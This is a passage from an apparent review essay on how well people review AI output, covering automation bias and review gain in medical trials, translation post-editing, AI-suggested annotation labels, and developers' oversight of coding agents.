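Knowing the subject generally helps people resist wrong advice, but how much it helps varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable with AI and 63% without it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

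*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among 20 doctors training in radiology. The doctors read 15 descriptions of fictional breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and an interpretation. For every case, some doctors saw an estimate that matched the radiologists' judgement, while others saw one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

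Early-stage trainees recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed among advanced trainees (90.7% and 89.3%), who had all completed a placement in breast imaging. They also recognised wrong estimates more readily, giving them a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage trainees.

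Surprisingly, the advanced trainees did much better than the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The trainees' task may have been easier, since the descriptions already stated what the images showed and half of the estimates were wrong by a wide margin. The experiment with trainees therefore probably overstates how well advanced training protects against subtle, occasional errors. The AI was also so poor that even the early-stage trainees improved on it, with an overall accuracy of about 61% against the AI's 50%, so automation bias and a positive review gain can occur together.

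AI literacy training teaches reviewers about AI, not about the subject they are reviewing. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had this training. The trial suggests that knowing an AI can be wrong is not enough to tell when it is, though the training may still have helped, because untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Effort, incentives and accountability

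People catch fewer errors when flagging one creates more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This gives some support to G9, the 2019 guideline on efficient correction, although the experiment varied whether participants had to make corrections, not how easy the corrections were to make.

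Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for good performance, which had no consistent effect. Recchia and colleagues paid some of their freelancers an extra $15 for each right answer, and online research still made them more confident in wrong AI answers. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied by target than when all targets earned the same. Rewarding particular targets changes what people look for, while a general bonus may only make them try harder.

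Dratsch suggests in the RSNA press release that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment didn't test this. Lawyers are already accountable for what they file, yet some have submitted AI-invented cases to courts. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in Georgia in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent cases nor the trial court that relied on them in its order had caught the error. Accountability gives people a reason to check, but not the time or knowledge to do it well. Without those, reviewers may be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

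### Rejecting right answers

Relying too little on AI can do as much damage as missing its errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns against both rejecting an algorithm's information and relying on it too much. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior doctors may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

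The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues contains a lot of underreliance, although its fame comes from the opposite problem. When the suggestion was right, even very experienced radiologists chose a different category about 18% of the time. At the reported rates, one of them would correct about 5.5 of the 12 wrong suggestions in the last 40 mammograms and change about 5 of the 28 right ones, for a net gain of half a mammogram. An inexperienced radiologist would correct 2.4 and spoil 5.7. If the AI had been right on 38 of the 40 and the rates had stayed the same, the very experienced radiologist would have corrected about 1 and spoiled almost 7. (Some of these changes may be small disagreements, since choosing a neighbouring category also counts as an error.)

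Encouraging people to scrutinise AI answers can make underreliance worse. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. These participants moved less towards the AI's answer than the others did when it was right, but no less when it was wrong.

Choosing sceptical reviewers carries a similar risk. In the emissions experiment, participants who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. That advantage might not hold with a more accurate AI, because sceptics would have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

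## What happens when doctors work with AI advice?

Advice from a language model often raises doctors' scores on diagnosis and treatment, but recent trials have not shown that doctors improve on the model's own answers. Most of these trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't and never score the AI alone, so they can measure how much AI helps doctors (augmentation) but not how much doctors improve the AI's answers (review gain).

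### The 2024 diagnosis trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used AI marked every part of the answers, so the scores reflect reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

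The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, and its median score was 92%. In their statistical model, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

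Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues think prompting may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave the model each case in full, whereas the doctors received no training, and 9 of the 25 with access had used ChatGPT at most once before. The researchers suggest teaching doctors to write better prompts, building ready-made prompts into hospital software, or having the chatbot point out findings that don't fit the diagnosis. Sánchez says doctors may also have anchored on their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, and notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

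The scores don't show whether a doctor saw GPT-4's full answer and replaced it with a worse one, or asked one narrow question and never saw a full answer to review. The difference matters a lot for judging review, because only in the first case did review make the answer worse.

### Do doctors change their decisions?

AI advice can help doctors only if they are willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether another 50 doctors would do so on a single case of possible heart trouble. The doctors watched an actor describe the symptoms, looked at a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Everyone saw the same prepared advice for the first two questions, but could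 ask GPT-4 whatever they liked for the last two.

Half of the doctors saw a white man play the patient, and half saw a Black woman use the same script. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman, so the advice helped both groups about equally.

Many of the gains came from the first question, about what to do with the patient. At first, 12% of the doctors chose the right answer, which was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Many then changed their answers, so stubbornness probably doesn't fully explain the 2024 result.

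The trial gives less evidence on whether doctors can tell good advice from bad, because it had no group that reconsidered without advice and no score for GPT-4 alone. The prepared advice on the first question also seems to have been right. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which would have reinforced the mistake most of the doctors had made.

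GPT-4 also had some help from the text summary it was given, which stated the abnormality on the heart tracing because the model could not read images at the time. Some doctors had missed this abnormality. The researchers doubt that the help mattered much, because the patient would have fallen into the same risk category without the abnormality.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can study bad advice directly by planting errors in AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which Sánchez also describes when discussing AI literacy. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. For half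 of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors with intact advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with altered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the altered-advice group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had intact advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the altered-advice group's first-choice accuracy on the other three cases would have been about 62%, nearly 29 points below the intact-advice group's average.

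The researchers attribute the fall to automation bias, but some of it may come from the loss of useful advice. Intact advice presumably helped the doctors who had it, so those with altered advice would have scored lower even if they had ignored every planted error. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no AI.

The same figures also contain some good news about review. If every planted error put a wrong diagnosis first, the altered advice was right in at most half of the cases, and doctors who could see it were right in 76%. That would be a large review gain, though over an AI far worse than anyone should deploy. (It would also include doctors who never looked at the advice.)

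*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimated how many mistakes doctors would have made even without seeing AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only about half. The researchers could therefore count how often a doctor made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

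When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. On these estimates, about 70% of the apparent copying would have happened without the AI, because doctors and AI tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The 17-point difference might be the effect of seeing bad advice, but the study was small and the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

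The assistant was still useful overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though consultations with it took about 11% longer. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The simulated patients and the assistant also both ran on versions of GPT-4o, which may have made the patients unusually easy for the assistant to understand. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

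### Heart patients and missed hallucinations

Some of the best evidence for augmentation comes from a trial of AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu et al., 2026) used the records of 107 patients whom doctors had referred to a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient. One of the two, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions in a chat window. One of three subspecialists then rated both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had AI help.

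| Subspecialists' ratings | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Missed important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The error rates correspond to 14 and 26 of the 107 assessments. The cardiologists worked from real patients' past records, and nobody's treatment depended on the result. The subspecialists also came from the centre where the team had developed AMIE's prompts, though different specialists had done that work. Even so, nearly halving serious errors is impressive.

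O'Sullivan and colleagues also say that cardiologists who oversee the model identify most of its *hallucinations*, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's records. The trial doesn't support this, because its figures for hallucinations come from the cardiologists who used AMIE, and any they failed to notice would not have been counted. These cardiologists reported no hallucinations in 91.6% of cases and a probably significant one in 6.5%.

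To calculate the share of AMIE's hallucinations that cardiologists caught, researchers would need to know the total. Cardiologists reported hallucinations in about 9 cases, which would be nearly all of them if AMIE hallucinated in 10 cases but a minority if it did so in 40. Finding the total would require checking AMIE's original assessments against the records, but the subspecialists rated only the cardiologists' final versions.

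The count may also be too high, because some of the reported hallucinations were diagnostic claims that contradicted the cardiologist's opinion, and AMIE may have been right about some of those. The researchers are reassured that AMIE withdrew false statements when challenged (it once invented an abnormality of the heart muscle and took it back), but a cardiologist has to suspect a statement is false before challenging it.

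The figures for omissions have the same weakness. Cardiologists reported that AMIE missed nothing in 93.5% of cases. But when they worked alone, their assessments lacked important content 37.4% of the time, so they may not be the best judges of what AMIE left out.

The trial had no AI-alone arm, although AMIE had filled in the same assessment form for every patient, so the subspecialists could have rated its answers too. An earlier study by the team, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), did include such ratings. It compared an earlier version of AMIE with three general cardiologists on 204 patients. Subspecialists preferred AMIE's answers in 5 of 10 categories and saw no clear difference in the others. Yet AMIE made clinically significant errors more often, so people can evidently prefer a more thorough answer even when it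 is more dangerous.

In the same study, the cardiologists returned to the cases after two months, saw AMIE's answers and revised their own. The subspecialists judged the revised response better than the cardiologist's first attempt in 63.7% of cases and worse in 3.4%. They did not compare it with AMIE's answer, so this result too shows augmentation.

Together, the two studies are weak evidence that review by cardiologists reduces AMIE's serious errors. If AMIE alone still made such errors more often than unassisted cardiologists, its rate in the 2026 trial would have been above their 24.3%, while cardiologists working with it had a rate of 13.1%. But both AMIE and the cardiologists had changed between the studies, and the newer AMIE may well make fewer errors.

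### One radiologist or two

The doctors in all these experiments worked with written cases, actors, simulations or old records. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in live breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The table uses figures from Sánchez's review.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
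|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are those doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, including some the screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Specificity*, the share of healthy women the screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

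The workload fell because the trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists still read every scan themselves, rather than approving or rejecting a finished AI report.

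MASAI is good evidence that AI can direct radiologists' attention well. A wrong suggestion can still mislead an individual radiologist, as in the experiment with simulated AI advice on mammograms, but in MASAI any such losses must have been smaller than the gains. The result is augmentation, because the comparison was with radiologists who had no AI. No women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial did not test whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

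Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and less from fewer cancers turning up later. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this *overdiagnosis*, or deaths from breast cancer.

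AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the live video. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because a doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the contrast between the colonoscopy trial and the 2024 diagnosis trial.

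Regular use of AI may make doctors worse at finding what the AI misses. At four Polish centres, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

### Fifteen seconds with a report

A busy clinic may leave very little time for review. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients at two Chinese hospitals and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial had 2,069 participants and 111 specialists. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report before seeing the patient, and consultations were 29% shorter than when specialists had only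 the patient's age and sex.

The main outcomes were consultation time and how smoothly doctors and patients thought the consultation had gone, not whether more patients received the right diagnosis. The researchers also looked for signs that specialists were copying the AI, and found that a classifier could barely distinguish clinical notes written after an AI report from other notes. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying, but the notes could also look alike because specialists mostly ignored the reports, or because the AI usually suggested what they would have written anyway. Reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in two thirds of cases and rarely conflicted. The remaining cases had no note to compare.

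### Doctors with AI against the AI alone

Very few trials score doctors alone, doctors with AI and the AI alone. One of them followed up the suggestion that doctors in the 2024 trial had prompted GPT-4 badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with detailed built-in instructions. The doctors pasted in each case, and the system produced a full analysis. It could also set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answers first and then revised them. (Horvitz, who designed LookOut in the 1990s, co-wrote both this study and the 2024 one.)

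*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a third trial, with 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), medians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
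| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

In the two later trials, doctors clearly did better with AI than without it, but the doctors don't beat the AI alone in any row of the table. The AI-first group, which comes closest to ordinary review, scored 2 points below the AI alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The AI's score may also be slightly too low, because the system listed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

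Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new design, since doctors alone and GPT-4 alone each scored about the same as in 2024. That seems plausible, though their participants had more experience with AI and also watched a live demonstration.

In the doctor-first group, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's response and made them worse in 12. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's output contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. It sometimes did this even though it was told to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who wants an independent check should therefore get the AI's answer before sharing their own.

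Trials of other medical tasks have had mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made treatment and testing decisions for five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* puts the gain from GPT-4 at 6.5 points and the extra time at about two minutes per case. The 2025 chest-pain study reports that the doctors again did no better than GPT-4 alone. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, saved doctors time in a trial but did not make them more accurate.

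Gains tend to be largest for doctors who know least about the problem. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. How much AI advice helps doctors is therefore a poor guide to how much their review improves the AI's output, because the doctors who benefit most from the advice are probably the least able to correct it.

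These trials mostly used GPT-4 or closely related models, which are now several generations old. Doctors have less to add when the model is stronger. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, also no longer a recent model, gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors. Doctors might still catch the model's worst mistakes if they reviewed its answers, but this comparison didn't test that.

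There is fairly strong evidence that doctors benefit from AI advice, but little evidence that their review improves that advice. The AMIE studies are the most promising exception, and the missing comparison could be made without a new trial. Subspecialists could rate the 107 assessments AMIE has already written, using the same form and without knowing their source, and count how many serious errors the cardiologists removed and how many they added.

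## What happens when people edit AI-written text, translations, labels and code?

Editing can greatly improve an AI's draft, but people often leave serious errors in place, even in drafts they change. An editor, unlike someone choosing between two answers, has to find each error and fix it without adding new ones. The correction rate is the share of errors the editor notices multiplied by the share of those they fix properly, so someone who notices 70% of errors and properly fixes 80% of those corrects 56%.

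The 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations included only one clear case of such editing, so studies of particular kinds of work are more informative.

### Replies to patients

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four.

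Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, while between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited messages as checked would overestimate how many errors its doctors caught.

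The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were hard to catch by proofreading, because the main fault was what the drafts left out. A doctor could agree with every sentence about stomach viruses and still send a dangerous reply. To notice the problem, they had to assess the child's symptoms for themselves, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. Only five of the 20 did. (Some of the others might have missed the signs without a draft too. Only a comparison group writing from scratch could show how many.)

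Even this performance could have produced a review gain. Each doctor fixed an average of about 1.3 of the four faulty drafts, so the number of correct replies would have risen unless they also spoiled more than about one in ten of the 14 sound drafts. But each doctor would still have sent about 2.7 faulty replies, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Specialists editing drafts in their own field may do better. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, summarise 23 studies, including one by Tailor and colleagues with 13 retina specialists. On 21 typical patient questions, answers that specialists produced with GPT-4 had the best overall information quality, ahead of the specialists' own answers and those of several chatbots. This is human-AI synergy, though on a small set of questions. Unedited answers from the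 older GPT-3.5 ranked first for empathy.

AI-drafted replies save clinicians little or no time. Reading a draft takes time even when the doctor keeps little of it. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, one doctor replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. Hu and colleagues describe a live study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. In another live study, reading and writing times didn't change. Clinicians in that study reported less workload and exhaustion, which may be worth having but doesn't show that the replies were better.

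Two other studies disagree about whether AI drafts save clinicians time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per response, a gain that reviewing and editing might offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. Comparing texts is an indirect way to estimate time, but the conclusion is plausible if the draft needs new medical reasoning as well as new wording.

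### Translations

Translators have edited machine output, a practice called *post-editing*, for decades. Its early record was mixed, with some studies finding faster work but lower quality. In a more careful test, *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator worked from scratch on some sentences and edited Google Translate's output on others. Raters then compared pairs of translations of the same sentence.

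Post-editing was faster and produced better translations in all three languages, though several of the German translators were faster without it. The result is augmentation because the study compared post-editing with unaided translation. Green and colleagues considered the raw machine translation of the time far worse than skilled people's work, so the editors very probably improved on it too.

Translation systems have become much better, but they still leave plenty to correct in specialised text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups edit French translations of English abstracts about natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. One group was 16 experts in the field. The other, which the researchers call "translators", was four people drawn from translators, linguists, and students and teachers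 of translation. The drafts came from three commercial systems: DeepL, Systran and eTranslation.

The researchers marked every error in 24 machine translations and in both groups' edited versions. They scored each text by subtracting its penalty points per 100 words from 100. A minor error counted for 1 point, a major one for 5 and a critical one for 25. The machine translations averaged 61.7.

| | Subject experts | Translators |
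|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine errors left as they were | 68 | 131 |
| New errors added | 33 | 26 |
| Average score after editing | 87.2 | 77.9 |

Both groups greatly improved the machine's output. The subject experts corrected about 72% of its errors and the translators about 54%, and each group removed more than seven errors for every one it added.

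The experts changed 81% of the machine's errors and the translators 63%. When they changed an error, the two groups fixed it about equally often, 89% and 85% of the time. So most of the experts' advantage came from acting on more errors. Some translators may have seen a flaw and left it, since translators learn to make only necessary changes when post-editing. But wrong technical terms were among the most common errors, and a translator who doesn't know the right term may not realise that the machine has used the wrong one.

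The comparison favoured the experts, because the researchers encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, where they already knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. Four people are too few to represent translators in general. The annotation tool also displayed the machine's version next to the edited one, so the people marking errors could tell which was which. The systems were dedicated translation programs, and general-purpose language models may leave fewer errors to correct.

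DeepL's translations scored highest before editing, but after editing they averaged 84.5, against 89.7 for Systran's. With so few texts, this could be chance. If it holds up, an organisation that plans to have people edit translations should compare systems after editing, because one system's errors may be easier to spot than another's.

An organisation that relies on automatic measures of quality could wrongly conclude that its editors add almost nothing. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, editing raised scores by less than one point out of 100 for both groups. *QE4PE* (2025) found a similar gap between human and automatic ratings. Human raters saw large improvements from post-editing, while a related automatic measure understated them and showed no improvement in biomedical texts.

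Edited translations may also stay closer to the machine's wording than fresh ones would. In the 2013 experiment, the machine's suggestions influenced what translators wrote, though they still produced new translations of their own. According to keyboard and mouse records, people working from scratch read, then drafted, then revised. With a machine translation on the screen, those phases disappeared, and pauses took up more of the time. Editors who never draft their own version have less to compare the machine's version with, which might make some errors harder to notice.

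### Labels

Researchers often need people to label text, for example to mark which comments express distrust of vaccines. They can study the labels or use them as an answer key for testing AI models. To save work, they may want to have a model suggest the labels and people check them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators recruited online. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal" as a reason for vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

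Without suggestions, the annotators' majority vote matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. Agreement rose even when the software disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote instead of 54. They may have spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

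Higher agreement doesn't mean that the labels became more accurate. Suppose a model labels yes-or-no items correctly 70% of the time and a person 80%. If they make mistakes independently, they agree on 62% of the items (both are right on 56% and both are wrong on 6%). If the person instead sees the model's labels and copies them on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 81%, but the person's accuracy falls to 75%.

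If a researcher uses those labels as an answer key, the model appears to be right 81% of the time, although its true accuracy is 70%. A second model that is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the first model's, would score only 62.5%, so the researcher would choose the worse model. With the person's unaided labels as the key, the two models would score 62% and 65%, which are both too low but rank the models correctly.

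Schroeder and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in their data. They scored GPT-4 using *F1*, which combines precision (here, the share of the model's labels that people also chose) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model also chose):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The model's labels were the same in both cases. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was measured against labels that Llama's own suggestions had influenced.

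Llama also matched GPT-4's labels better (0.62) than it matched people's. Labels influenced by one model could therefore inflate the scores of other models that make similar judgements, and testing a different model wouldn't fully solve the problem.

The suggestions could also change what a study concludes about people. Unaided annotators found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which made this one of the more common personal motives instead of the rarest. Suggestions also inflate agreement between annotators, which researchers treat as a sign of reliable labels. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the software highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

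Some of the new labels may have been improvements, because annotators had twenty labels to keep in mind and a suggestion could remind them of one they had overlooked. These quotes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't establish which set of labels was more accurate. But it shows that the labels people approved were no longer an independent check on the model. Researchers who want such a check need at least a sample labelled by people who haven't seen the suggestions.

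### Code

Unlike editors of prose, software developers can run code to see whether it works. It is less clear how well they review AI-written code. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both better and worse quality. They cite an industry report in which 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it.

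In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about overseeing software agents that can make changes across a whole project. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews give more detail about what developers say they do, but they don't show how many defects developers found or missed, or how long review took.

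Developers did much of their oversight before the agent had produced anything to review. They restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched agents at work. They mostly discussed reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

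An agent asked to fix one problem may also change code elsewhere, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix. If a full review takes 20 minutes and half of all versions need another fix, a task will need two reviews on average, or 40 minutes.

Faced with this much work, the developers took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, skimmed the code or the agent's summary, or accepted code that passed its tests. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know.

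Tests are probably the best of these shortcuts, but they only cover the cases someone thought of. If the agent has misunderstood the request and also writes the tests, the code can pass them and still do the wrong thing. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured what the product's designers wanted. Reviewers would still have to notice what the tests leave out.

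The effort developers put into review also varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Even if someone measured the average rate of review, it would therefore be a poor guide to how much review the most important code gets.

Dhanorkar and colleagues cite one measured result on output, a study by Sarkar in which organisations using the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, merged 26% more changes into their projects than organisations that didn't use it. The figure counts merged changes whether or not they were correct. If the same people spent the same total hours reviewing 26% more changes, they would have about 21% less time for each.

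### Checking an error and doing the work alone

The four kinds of work differ in how an editor can confirm an error, and in whether they could have managed without the AI.

| | How an editor can verify an error | Could the editor do the task alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient replies | Look up a drug name or guideline; assess the symptoms again to find an omission | Usually |
| Translations | Compare each sentence with the original, with knowledge of the technical terms | Usually, though translators may lack the terms and subject experts the practice |
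| Interpretive labels | Often impossible to settle; compare with independent annotators | Yes |
| Code | Run it and test it; read it for faults that the tests don't cover | Often, but not in an unfamiliar language |

People who can do a task alone know enough to recognise errors, but they may not use that knowledge. The annotators could have labelled the quotes themselves, yet they still adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. A developer who couldn't have done the task alone is less able to recognise errors. One developer interviewed had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

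Reviewers can also miss errors that are easy to verify. Anyone can look up the name of a medicine, yet at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelled one. The editors of translations corrected a larger share of errors, perhaps partly because they saw so many. The machine translations contained about one error for every ten words of the original, many of them minor, so editors had constant reminders to keep looking. In contrast, 14 of the doctors' 18 drafts were sound. People searching images for a target become less watchful when targets are rare. If editors do too, they may miss a larger share of the errors in machine translations as the systems improve.

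## Can review be directed to the outputs most likely to be wrong?

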